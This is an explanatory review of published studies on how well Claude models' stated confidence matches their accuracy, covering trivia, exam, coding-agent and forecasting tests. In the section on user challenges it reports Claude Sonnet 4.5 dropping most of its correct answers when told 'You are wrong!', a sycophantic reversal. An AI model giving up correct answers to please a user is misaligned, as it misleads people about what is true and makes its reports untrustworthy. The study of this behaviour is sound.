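They also changed the confidence signal in Gemma. They took its average activations over 25 high-confidence answers and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, using only correct answers. Adding this difference to Gemma's activations while it worked on 500 questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more. This test covers far more questions than the four prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the researchers chose the answers by how far Gemma's confidence in its best option exceeded its confidence in abstaining, so the difference may partly reflect the decision to abstain. Their follow-up analysis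 indicates that most of the effect came from shifting confidence between the options.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in its first answer. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did, but they helped predict when each model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for those probabilities.

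## Tests that ask Claude for a percentage

Outside researchers usually test Claude's calibration by giving it questions with known answers, asking for an answer and the probability that it is right, and comparing the probabilities with the results. They have tested models from Claude 1 to Claude Sonnet 5 this way. The gap between average confidence and accuracy ranges from one or two percentage points to more than 40. For Claude Sonnet 4 alone, the gap varies across most of that range, depending on the questions.

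### One guess or several

In 2023 Tian and colleagues tested Claude 1 and Claude 2 on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The models answered without multiple-choice options, and a GPT model judged whether each answer matched the reference. The basic prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. Other versions asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers scored only the guess with the highest probability. For comparison, they estimated the internal confidence of the Claude models and Llama-2-70B from agreement among ten sampled answers.

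| ECE | Ten samples | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1, trivia | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, science | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, misconceptions | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2, trivia | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2, science | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2, misconceptions | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.359 | 0.274 |

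With a single guess, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling on one of the three tests for Claude 1 and on two for Claude 2. The models differed more on the study's second score, which measures accuracy as the least confident answers are removed. On that score, stated confidence did worse than sampling on all three tests for Claude 1 (0.839 against 0.915 on trivia, for example) but better on all three for Claude 2, by a wide margin on misconceptions (0.573 against 0.319).

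The comparison probably favours stated confidence because Tian and colleagues sampled Claude at its default setting of the time, which kept only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 70%. If the first word of one answer has a 75% chance, Claude picks it every time under that setting. Ten samples can then all agree even though the model gives other answers a 25% chance. The GPT models in the study had no such cutoff.

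On science questions, asking Claude 2 for four guesses instead of one cut its ECE from 0.204 to 0.048. The idea came from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. The extra guesses seem to have corrected the overall level of Claude 2's confidence without improving the order of its confidences. The second score, which reflects that order, fell from 0.776 to 0.711. After the researchers rescaled each set of confidences with a fitted temperature, the Brier score was slightly worse with four guesses (0.216) than with one (0.201). Rescaling alone, which needed only about 200 graded answers, lowered the single-guess ECE to 0.054.

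### A second look at the reasoning

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other reasoning models: DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The five question sets were ARC-Challenge and GPQA (science), MMLU (exam subjects), SimpleQA (short facts) and StrategyQA (questions that require unstated reasoning steps). The simplest of the four prompts asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. The others asked the model to work step by step, to give a confidence for each step, or to list five guesses first.

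Averaged over the four prompts, Claude had the lowest ECE on three of the five sets, and DeepSeek R1 had the lowest on StrategyQA and GPQA. Claude was still overconfident on the harder sets, particularly when it stated a confidence of around 60% or 80%.

Claude's confidence also responded to difficulty more than the other models' did. If a model states the same high confidence for every question, its ECE falls by exactly as much as its accuracy rises, so the correlation between ECE and accuracy is −1. Gemini's correlation was −1, and Claude's was −0.69. Each correlation is based on only five points, one per question set.

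Mei and colleagues then tried to improve the confidence estimates by giving the model's reasoning and answer to a fresh session of the same model and asking how likely the answer was to be right. One version of the prompt was neutral, a second asked for flaws in the reasoning, and a third asked for flaws but left out the original confidence. Looking for flaws improved the calibration of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude's worse. The share of Claude's answers rated between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, and the share in almost every confidence range below 80% shrank.

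For example, on one chemistry question, Claude chose the wrong option with 90% confidence. Its confidence rose to 95% after the neutral review, and also after the second version, in which it reported no significant flaws. o3-mini also got the question wrong, but its confidence fell from 95% to 75% when the prompt asked it to find flaws in its answer.

Mei and colleagues suggest that the cause may be details of Claude that Anthropic doesn't publish. Another possibility is that Claude's mistakes were harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found for stronger models' errors. A review also can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and SimpleQA was one of the two sets on which Claude's calibration worsened most.

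Increasing the reasoning budget had a smaller effect. On questions that a model got wrong at all three budgets, ECE rose by 2 points for Claude and 7 points for o3-mini from the lowest budget to the highest. Because these answers are all wrong, ECE here equals the model's average confidence.

### Life expectancy and the hard-easy effect

Most tests don't show whether a model is overconfident because it misjudges itself or because the questions are hard for it. Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that controls for this. The model guesses an American's age at death from the person's sex and an age they have already reached. It also states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

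The researchers didn't need to know when any real person died, because US life tables give the true probability that a guess is close enough:

$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here *k* is the guess, *r* the permitted error in years, *a* the age already reached and *s* the sex. *S<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *s*) is the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*) is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average.

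All three Claude models in the study came close to that limit, so they differed mainly in confidence. Claude 3 Haiku scored 53.0% and stated an average confidence of 79.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54.5% and stated 53.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.0% and stated 49.8%. Their ECEs were 0.267, 0.040 and 0.063, respectively.

Claude 3 Haiku's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the task. Michael and colleagues defined a question's difficulty as one minus the best achievable score, and measured how fast overconfidence rose with it. If a model achieves the best possible score but always states the same confidence, each extra point of difficulty lowers its accuracy by a point and raises its overconfidence by a point, for a slope of 1. Claude 3 Haiku's slope was 0.996. The slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 were 0.180 and 0.327, so their confidence fell by roughly 0.8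 and 0.7 points for each point of difficulty.

Some models had probably memorized the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found them in only three answers from the three Claude models combined, so memorization probably doesn't explain the two Sonnets' good results.

Overconfidence that grows with difficulty and turns into underconfidence on easy questions is called the hard-easy effect. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and moves less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's average confidence *c* depends on its accuracy *a* as

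$$c=0.4+0.5a$$

Suppose a model's average stated confidence equals half its accuracy plus 40 percentage points. On a test where it gets 40% right, its stated confidence is 60%, so it is 20 points overconfident. At 80% accuracy, the two match. At 95% accuracy, its stated confidence is 87.5%, so it is 7.5 points underconfident. An easy test and a hard test can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

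Michael and colleagues' other five sets show this pattern in Claude. In four of them, the model gave its own answers. In the fifth, the hallucination set, the prompt supplied an answer, presented it as the model's own, and asked for the probability that it was correct. About half of these supplied answers were false. The table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Questions | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
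|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | −9.7 | −4.8 | −5.2 |
| Reading passages (SAT) | −20.9 | −13.5 | −16.2 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | +11.6 | +12.4 | +7.7 |
| Life expectancy (LifeEval) | +26.7 | −1.4 | −4.2 |
| Supplied answers (HaluEval) | +36.5 | +7.8 | +43.6 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | +38.3 | +39.1 | +26.1 |

All three models were underconfident on the science and reading questions, where they scored 88% or more, and very overconfident on the logic puzzles, where none reached 50%. The logic result comes from only 86 puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form. The prompt limited the written reasoning to 100 words. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 still solved at least 95% of the puzzles, which suggests that the two Claude Sonnets did not use a long private chain of reasoning.

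Difficulty doesn't explain everything in the table, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence averaged 59.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 95.7% on the same supplied answers. Even if Sonnet 4 gave 100% to every true answer, its confidence in the false ones must have averaged at least 91%.

### Underconfidence in Claude Opus 4.6

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested six Claude models on 200 new four-option questions that they keep private, so that no model can have trained on them. A quarter of the questions require picturing physical events, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The rest are precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" details such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means a random guess.

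Each model answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and Claude 76.0%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105.

Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Its ECE was 0.069, which means its stated probabilities were at most about 7 points too low on average. They covered the whole range, and its answers were right more often when the stated probability was higher.

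Some of the underconfidence probably comes from the test. On the unknowable questions, the better models gave confidences of about 25% but were right far more often than that. A model has no way to work out the colour of the kiosk, so the wrong options were probably a little easier to rule out than the author intended. The volunteer got 28% of these questions right.

The older Claude models did worse. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251, both worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. Larger Claude models beat smaller ones of the same generation. The scores varied little between runs, but all three runs used the same 200 questions, so that stability doesn't show how the models would do on a different set.

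### Claude Sonnet 5 on text and images

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much larger question sets. They asked ten models 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and eight models 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which combines text with images. For MMLU-Pro, they requested one letter, a justification of no more than 30 words and a probability from 1 to 100.

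Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated model on the text questions, with an accuracy of 87.3% on the 7,561 questions for which it returned a usable answer. If the other 439 were harder than average, the result makes the model look somewhat better than it is.

On the image questions, all eight models were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident by 10.1 points, and its ECE was 0.108. The two figures would be equal if it were overconfident at every confidence level, so it must have been overconfident at nearly all of them. Other models were far more overconfident, by up to 59.6 points. The image questions were also harder than the text questions, with no model scoring above 63.5%, so the hard-easy effect could explain much of the difference between the text and image results.

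### Questions that models had failed, and questions about the future

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions, and its leaderboard reports calibration as well as accuracy. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, computes a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error from each model's stated confidence:

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

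The symbols mean the same as in the ECE formula. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups. If half the answers are in groups with no gap and half are in groups with a 40-point gap, the ECE is 20 points and the RMS error is about 28.

The organizers tried candidate questions on leading models and kept the ones they got wrong. This makes models look overconfident even if they aren't. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a test made up of those 200, it would have 80% confidence and no right answers. A model that wasn't used in the filtering is affected less, but still somewhat, because models tend to make the same mistakes. SimpleQA has the same bias, since its makers kept only questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once.

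The newer Claude models answer more than half of *Humanity's Last Exam* correctly. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration. A model with 55.5% accuracy would have an RMS calibration error of 44.5 points if it always claimed 100% confidence, and zero if its confidence matched its accuracy.

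Forecasting questions avoid the problem of hand-picked failures because nobody knows the answers when the questions are written. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced KalshiBench, which takes yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The test used 300 questions, all settled after every model's training data ended.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 on 300 questions, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Expert human forecasters typically score between 0.15 and 0.20 on similar questions, with an ECE of about 0.03 to 0.05. But they weren't answering the same questions, and a Brier score depends on how predictable the events are. The study also used only one prompt.

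### The results side by side

A dash means that the score shown doesn't reveal a direction.

| Model | Questions | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | Trivia, science and misconceptions, one guess | ECE 0.05 to 0.44 | – |
| Claude 2 | The same questions, one guess | ECE 0.07 to 0.35 | – |
| Claude 2 | The same questions, four guesses | ECE 0.05 to 0.27 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Six sets, including life expectancy | ECE 0.11 to 0.42 | Over on four, under on two |
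| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same six sets | ECE 0.04 to 0.39 | Over on three, under on three |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Facts, science, exams and reasoning | Lowest ECE of four models on three of five sets | Over on the harder sets |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same six sets as Claude 3 Haiku | ECE 0.05 to 0.45 | Over on three, under on three |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes-or-no forecasts | Brier 0.227 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Private four-option questions | Brier 0.103, ECE 0.069 | Under on all four types |
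| Claude Sonnet 5 | Exam questions in text | Best calibrated model tested | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Questions with images | ECE 0.108 | Over by 10.1 points |

Newer models mostly do better, but the table can't measure the trend, because no two of the studies used the same questions and prompt.

### Is the percentage only generated text?

A language model produces "85%" the same way it produces any other word, so some critics doubt that the number means anything. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that training on text shows a model how confident people sound, but not how reliable they are. They conclude that calibration has to come from outside the model. All three work with the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper promotes a different kind of model, trained directly on numerical records.

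They are right about where the number comes from, but the results above can test whether it carries information. A model that stated its own overall accuracy beside every answer would have a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For Claude Opus 4.6 on the private questions, that is 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.182. Its actual score was 0.103. Five of the six Claude models in that test scored better than their own equivalent figures, including Claude Opus 4.1, which did worse than the random guesser but scored 0.191 against 0.220. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than its equivalent figure, scoring 0.251 against 0.244.

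A weakness of this test is that its four types of question differ greatly in difficulty, so a model could beat the constant just by stating a high number for arithmetic and 25% for kiosks. Those numbers would give real information about the type of question, but not about the particular answer. LifeEval has the same weakness, since guessing within 20 years is obviously easier than guessing within one. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated ratings help predict abstention, which is better evidence that the ratings reflect more than visible difficulty, though it doesn't come from Claude.

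Stated percentages can be useful even when they are wrong. Choi and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy by grouping its answers by stated confidence and checking a random sample from each group. This works even if the confidence is poorly calibrated, because it is used only to group the answers, and accuracy is measured from the checks. With 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its share of the answers. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping helped only slightly for that model.

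The claim that calibration must come from outside is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as outside. Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a Brier penalty, and the model still produced its confidence as generated text. Graded answers corrected that confidence during training, and the model then needed no external adjustment on similar questions. Its calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions, which supports Vandeventer and colleagues' further point that self-assessment gets worse when the questions change.

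The objection is correct for some models and tasks. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence on LifeEval carried almost no information about its chance of being right, and Claude Sonnet 4 reported near certainty in false answers that the prompt attributed to it. A user can't tell from the number alone whether a task is one of these cases.

### Why the rankings change

Two of the studies compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with DeepSeek R1 and got opposite results. Mei and colleagues found Claude better calibrated overall, while in Michael and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek R1 had the lower ECE on five of the six sets. Much of the reversal probably comes from accuracy, since high confidence adds little calibration error on questions that a model almost always gets right. DeepSeek R1 solved 95% of the logic puzzles and stated nearly 100% confidence, for an ECE of 0.05. Claude solved 42% and stated 81% confidence, for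 an ECE of 0.39.

A cautious model has the opposite problem. OpenAI's o3 stated an average confidence of about 83% on both the true-or-false trivia and the science questions. It got 86% of the trivia right and had the lowest ECE of the five reasoning models, but it got 98% of the science questions right and had the highest ECE.

Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on the metric. On the private questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a worse ECE (0.141 against 0.110). Opus 4.5 was more accurate, which improves a Brier score, but its higher ECE means its percentages were further from its actual success rates. GPT-5 at its standard setting also has a slightly better ECE than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.067 against 0.069), though the difference is well within the variation between runs. Scores with the same name may also be calculated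 differently. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, which leaves it unclear whether they squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

The same prompt can affect models differently, so no single wording gives a neutral comparison. Asking for several guesses greatly lowered Claude 2's ECE on science questions. When Mei and colleagues asked for five guesses, the ECEs of DeepSeek R1, Gemini and o3-mini fell, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became less accurate and less well calibrated. They suspect that listing false alternatives led Claude to switch to one of them. With that prompt, Claude still had the lowest ECE of the four, but by a much smaller margin.

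## Claude's confidence before a task, after it and under challenge

Most of the tests so far asked Claude for one confidence percentage right after one answer. Other researchers ask before Claude starts a task, ask again while it works, or dispute its answer to see how it responds.

One rule helps in reading these studies. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets this target for a model's confidence *c<sub>t</sub>* at step *t* of a task:

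$$c_t\approx P(Y=1\mid h_t)$$

*Y* is 1 if the task ends in success, and *h<sub>t</sub>* is everything the model has seen so far. Averaged over many tasks, the right-hand side equals the overall success rate at every step. The estimate for a single task should change as evidence comes in, but the increases and decreases should cancel out across tasks. A model that succeeds on 27% of tasks should predict 27% on average before it starts, halfway through and at the end. If the average drifts, the estimates were wrong at some stage.

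### Predicting success on programming tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on this kind of prediction. The first resembles P(IK), except that the model writes its estimate as a percentage. They asked Claude, GPT and Llama models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a later failure would have serious consequences. The models tried the tasks in a separate session. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task there before predicting the result.

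Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to have a higher AUROC. The GPT and Llama models showed neither trend. Most of the Claude models had a lower AUROC than several competitors. Barkan and colleagues give the results for individual models as charts. A trend across so few models could easily fail to hold for the next one.

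### Learning from failed contracts

In the second experiment, the model acted as a contractor. It received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each offer. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and the whole history stayed in the conversation. The researchers ran 512 such sequences for each model and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them.

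If a model accepts a share *a* of the tasks it can solve and a share *b* of those it can't, its expected profit per offer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

A perfect judge would earn 50 cents per offer, and a model that accepts everything would earn nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought its acceptance rate down to roughly the ideal 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about zero throughout. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits most, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

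Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more, but its AUROC did not improve, so it did not get better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Profit also depends on how selective a model is. Suppose a model accepts 95% of solvable tasks and 90% of unsolvable ones, and earns 2.5 cents per offer. If it becomes more selective and accepts 65% of solvable tasks and 35% of unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents per offer, even if it ranks the tasks exactly as before.

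Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues explain this by risk aversion, which they found in every model. A model that weighs losing a dollar twice as heavily as winning one should accept only above a 67% chance of success. If many of its estimates lie just above 67%, a small drop in confidence turns many acceptances into refusals. The models' decisions closely followed such thresholds, but their estimates were too high. Every model's average prediction stayed above 50% even after it had seen that it failed about half the time.

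Some of the improvement may come from instructing the model to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful. The experiment is also a limited test of self-knowledge. To give every model the same odds, the researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so a model could do well by learning which tasks are hard for models in general.

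### Estimates during long tasks

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a real software problem over many steps. After each tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. According to the prompt, the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than solving the task.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected models' estimates to improve as they got to know each problem. The Sonnets' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on the others slowly caught up. Several of them got better again at separating successes from failures when the researchers asked for a final estimate after submission. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't.

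In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and it solved 27. A separate session of the same model made the confidence estimates, reading the partial work at three points and the finished code at the end.

| When Claude Opus 4.5 gave its estimate | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
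| A quarter of the way through | 58% | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Halfway | 37% | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 17% | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| After the work was finished | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Calibration improved up to the halfway point, but only because average confidence moved closer to 27%. Confidence fell during 97% of the tasks, and it fell slightly more on those that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Stopping work when Claude's confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful attempts as well as failed ones.

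Confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also got their estimates from different sources. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh session to inspect unfinished code for signs of confusion. In both studies, Claude's discrimination got worse late in the task, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure of this for Opus 4.5. Its AUROC before work began was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.78, which overlaps heavily with the interval for finished code, 0.42 to 0.67.

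*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns against pooling the estimates from every step into one score. A model that gave easy tasks 90% and hard tasks 40% from start to finish could get a good AUROC even though its estimates never responded to anything that happened during the work. Comparing tasks at the same stage, as both studies did, avoids mixing early steps with late ones but doesn't remove differences in difficulty.

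Telling the reviewing session to look for bugs lowered the ECE for finished code from 0.37 to 0.24 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. Claude's estimates dropped by 16 points on failed attempts and by 8 on successful ones, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Mei and colleagues had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration got worse when it looked for flaws in its own reasoning. The results may differ because a session reviewing code can open other files and find new evidence.

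### Before and after a quiz

Psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University compared chatbots with people on the same questions in five studies, two of which included Claude (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*). In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and 110 people answered 22 trivia questions of the form "more or fewer than 75?". In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and another 110 people answered 30 similar questions about an unnamed university, using data that nobody could look up. In both studies, each Claude model took the quiz 100 times.

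All of them estimated their total score before the quiz, following a short practice round with feedback, and again after the quiz, which gave no feedback. The last column is the average distance between estimate and score in a single run, first for the estimate before the quiz, then for the one after.

| | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivia, 22 questions** | | | | |
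| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.2, then 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.5, then 2.1 |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.5, then 3.7 |
| **University, 30 questions** | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.1, then 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 4.0, then 3.6 |
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.8, then 4.3 |

The Claude models estimated their total scores better than people did, though Haiku's advantage after the university quiz was only marginally significant. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's summary by Bittel, reports that only the people adjusted their expectations afterwards. That description fits ChatGPT and Gemini better than Claude. Haiku's estimates became more accurate after both quizzes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's became more accurate after the trivia. People's estimates showed only a marginal improvement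 after the university quiz and none after the trivia.

Knowing roughly how many answers are right is much easier than knowing which ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated its total on the university quiz to within about one question, but its confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 0.65 on the trivia, and Haiku scored 0.48 and 0.54. The results are also less firm than the statistics suggest. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that 100 runs of one model aren't like 100 different people, because the model tends to repeat its answers. Each quiz also had only one small set of questions.

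### Drift over a conversation

A long conversation might change Claude's confidence even if nobody adds new information. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models under three conditions. In the first, the model answered each question once. In the second, it answered and then received four neutral requests, such as to elaborate or explain its reasoning, so it built on its own earlier replies. In the third, it answered the same question five times in separate sessions.

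Claude's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points between the first and fifth turns of the conversation, and by 0.4 points over the separate sessions. Harshavardhan had predicted a rise. He had written 150 questions, but to save money he used only 15 per model in the conversations, five each on facts, technical problems and open-ended topics. Almost all of the drop in the conversations came from the five open-ended questions, on which confidence fell by 9.4 points, from about 87% to 78%. It fell by 0.2 points on the technical questions and didn't change on the factual ones.

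It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Only one follow-up request mentioned confidence, by asking what the model was most and least sure of. That request appeared once per conversation at a random turn, which doesn't explain how the study obtained a percentage at both the first turn and the fifth.

The calibration errors are even harder to interpret. Claude's ECE over the five turns was 0.352, 0.115, 0.344, 0.076 and 0.320. The high values probably come mostly from the open-ended questions, which by design have no single correct answer but were still graded as right or wrong. If Claude states 87% confidence on a third of the questions and is graded wrong on all of them, those questions alone add 0.29 to its ECE.

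In the separate sessions, Claude's ECE dropped from 0.292 the first time to 0.055 the second. Separate sessions share no memory, so Claude can't have improved from seeing the question again, which is Harshavardhan's explanation. A change in how the open-ended answers were graded is a more likely cause. The small fall in stated confidence doesn't depend on the grading, and it may be reasonable, since explaining an opinion at length can reveal arguments against it.

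Confidence can also rise during an argument. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions over three rounds and privately state their chance of winning after each speech. In some debates, a model faced a copy of itself, so the two sides' actual chances had to average 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's opening estimates averaged 71% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averaged 56%, with 12 estimates from each model. When the prompt stated that the chance was exactly 50%, they averaged 55% and 50%.

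When the ten models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64% to 75% during the debates, even though each side had read its opponent's arguments by the end. Prasad and Nguyen had assigned each model a side to defend, which may be why the opposing arguments didn't lower its confidence.

### When the user says "You are wrong!"

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models respond when a user challenges their answers. They gave the models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then tried three replies to each answer in separate copies of the conversation: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for a confidence from 1 to 100. They sent all three replies whether the answer was right or wrong, and included no argument or hint.

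| Model | Right at first | Right answers dropped after "Are you sure?" | Right answers dropped after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |

When the user flatly contradicted it, Claude abandoned 71% of its right answers and corrected 11 of its 69 wrong ones, which left it with 49 right answers out of 200. A mild question barely reduced Claude's accuracy but greatly reduced GPT-5.2's, so a model's reaction to one wording doesn't reliably predict its reaction to another. Saadat and Nemzer suspect that training on human preferences taught Claude to defer, because people may reward a polite correction more than a firm defence.

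Claude's stated confidence was nevertheless informative. The researchers scored it by adding the stated number for each right answer, subtracting it for each wrong one and dividing the total by 200. Claude got 131 answers right and 69 wrong and scored +39.4, which is possible only if its average confidence was at least 24 points higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones.

The score is a poor measure of calibration. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, stating a confidence of *x* earns *x*(2*q* − 1) on average, so a model maximizes its score by claiming 100 whenever *q* is above one half. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, +69.0, which is what it would have earned by claiming 100 on every question. The same strategy would have given Claude +31.

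The researchers' other score, for robustness under challenge, has a similar flaw. They designed it to reward justified corrections and penalize unjustified changes, but it equals the average of a model's accuracy before and after the challenge. Claude's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 24.5% after "You are wrong!", so it scored 45 out of 100. The counts of dropped answers are more useful than either score.

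Claude can be well calibrated on single questions and still abandon right answers in this way when challenged. Suppose Claude solves a puzzle correctly and says it is 90% sure. The user replies "You are wrong", and Claude apologizes and gives a different, wrong answer. A calibration test would record only the first answer, as a right answer at 90% confidence. If Claude gives 100 such answers and 90 are right, its calibration is perfect. If the user then contradicts all 100 and Claude reacts at the rates above, it abandons 64 right answers, corrects one or two wrong ones and ends up with about 28 right. Saadat and Nemzer asked for confidence in a separate copy of each conversation and didn't report it for the abandoned answers, so the real rate of abandoning right answers at 90% confidence could be lower.

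Calibration on the first answer concerns what Claude knows at that point. What it should do next depends on how much the objection reveals:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

At 90% confidence, the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. The user in this experiment objected to every answer, so an objection was no evidence of a mistake and the odds should have stayed the same. But Claude couldn't have known the user would do this, and real users often have a reason to object. If a user objects to 80% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones, an objection lowers the odds to 9 to 8, or about 53% confidence.

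Even when its confidence in an answer falls, Claude should usually keep the answer and report the lower confidence. When its first answer was wrong, its second was right only 16% of the time. If the first answer has a 47% chance of being wrong, a replacement would be right about 7% of the time, compared with 53% for the original.

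## Whether Claude's hedges match its error rates

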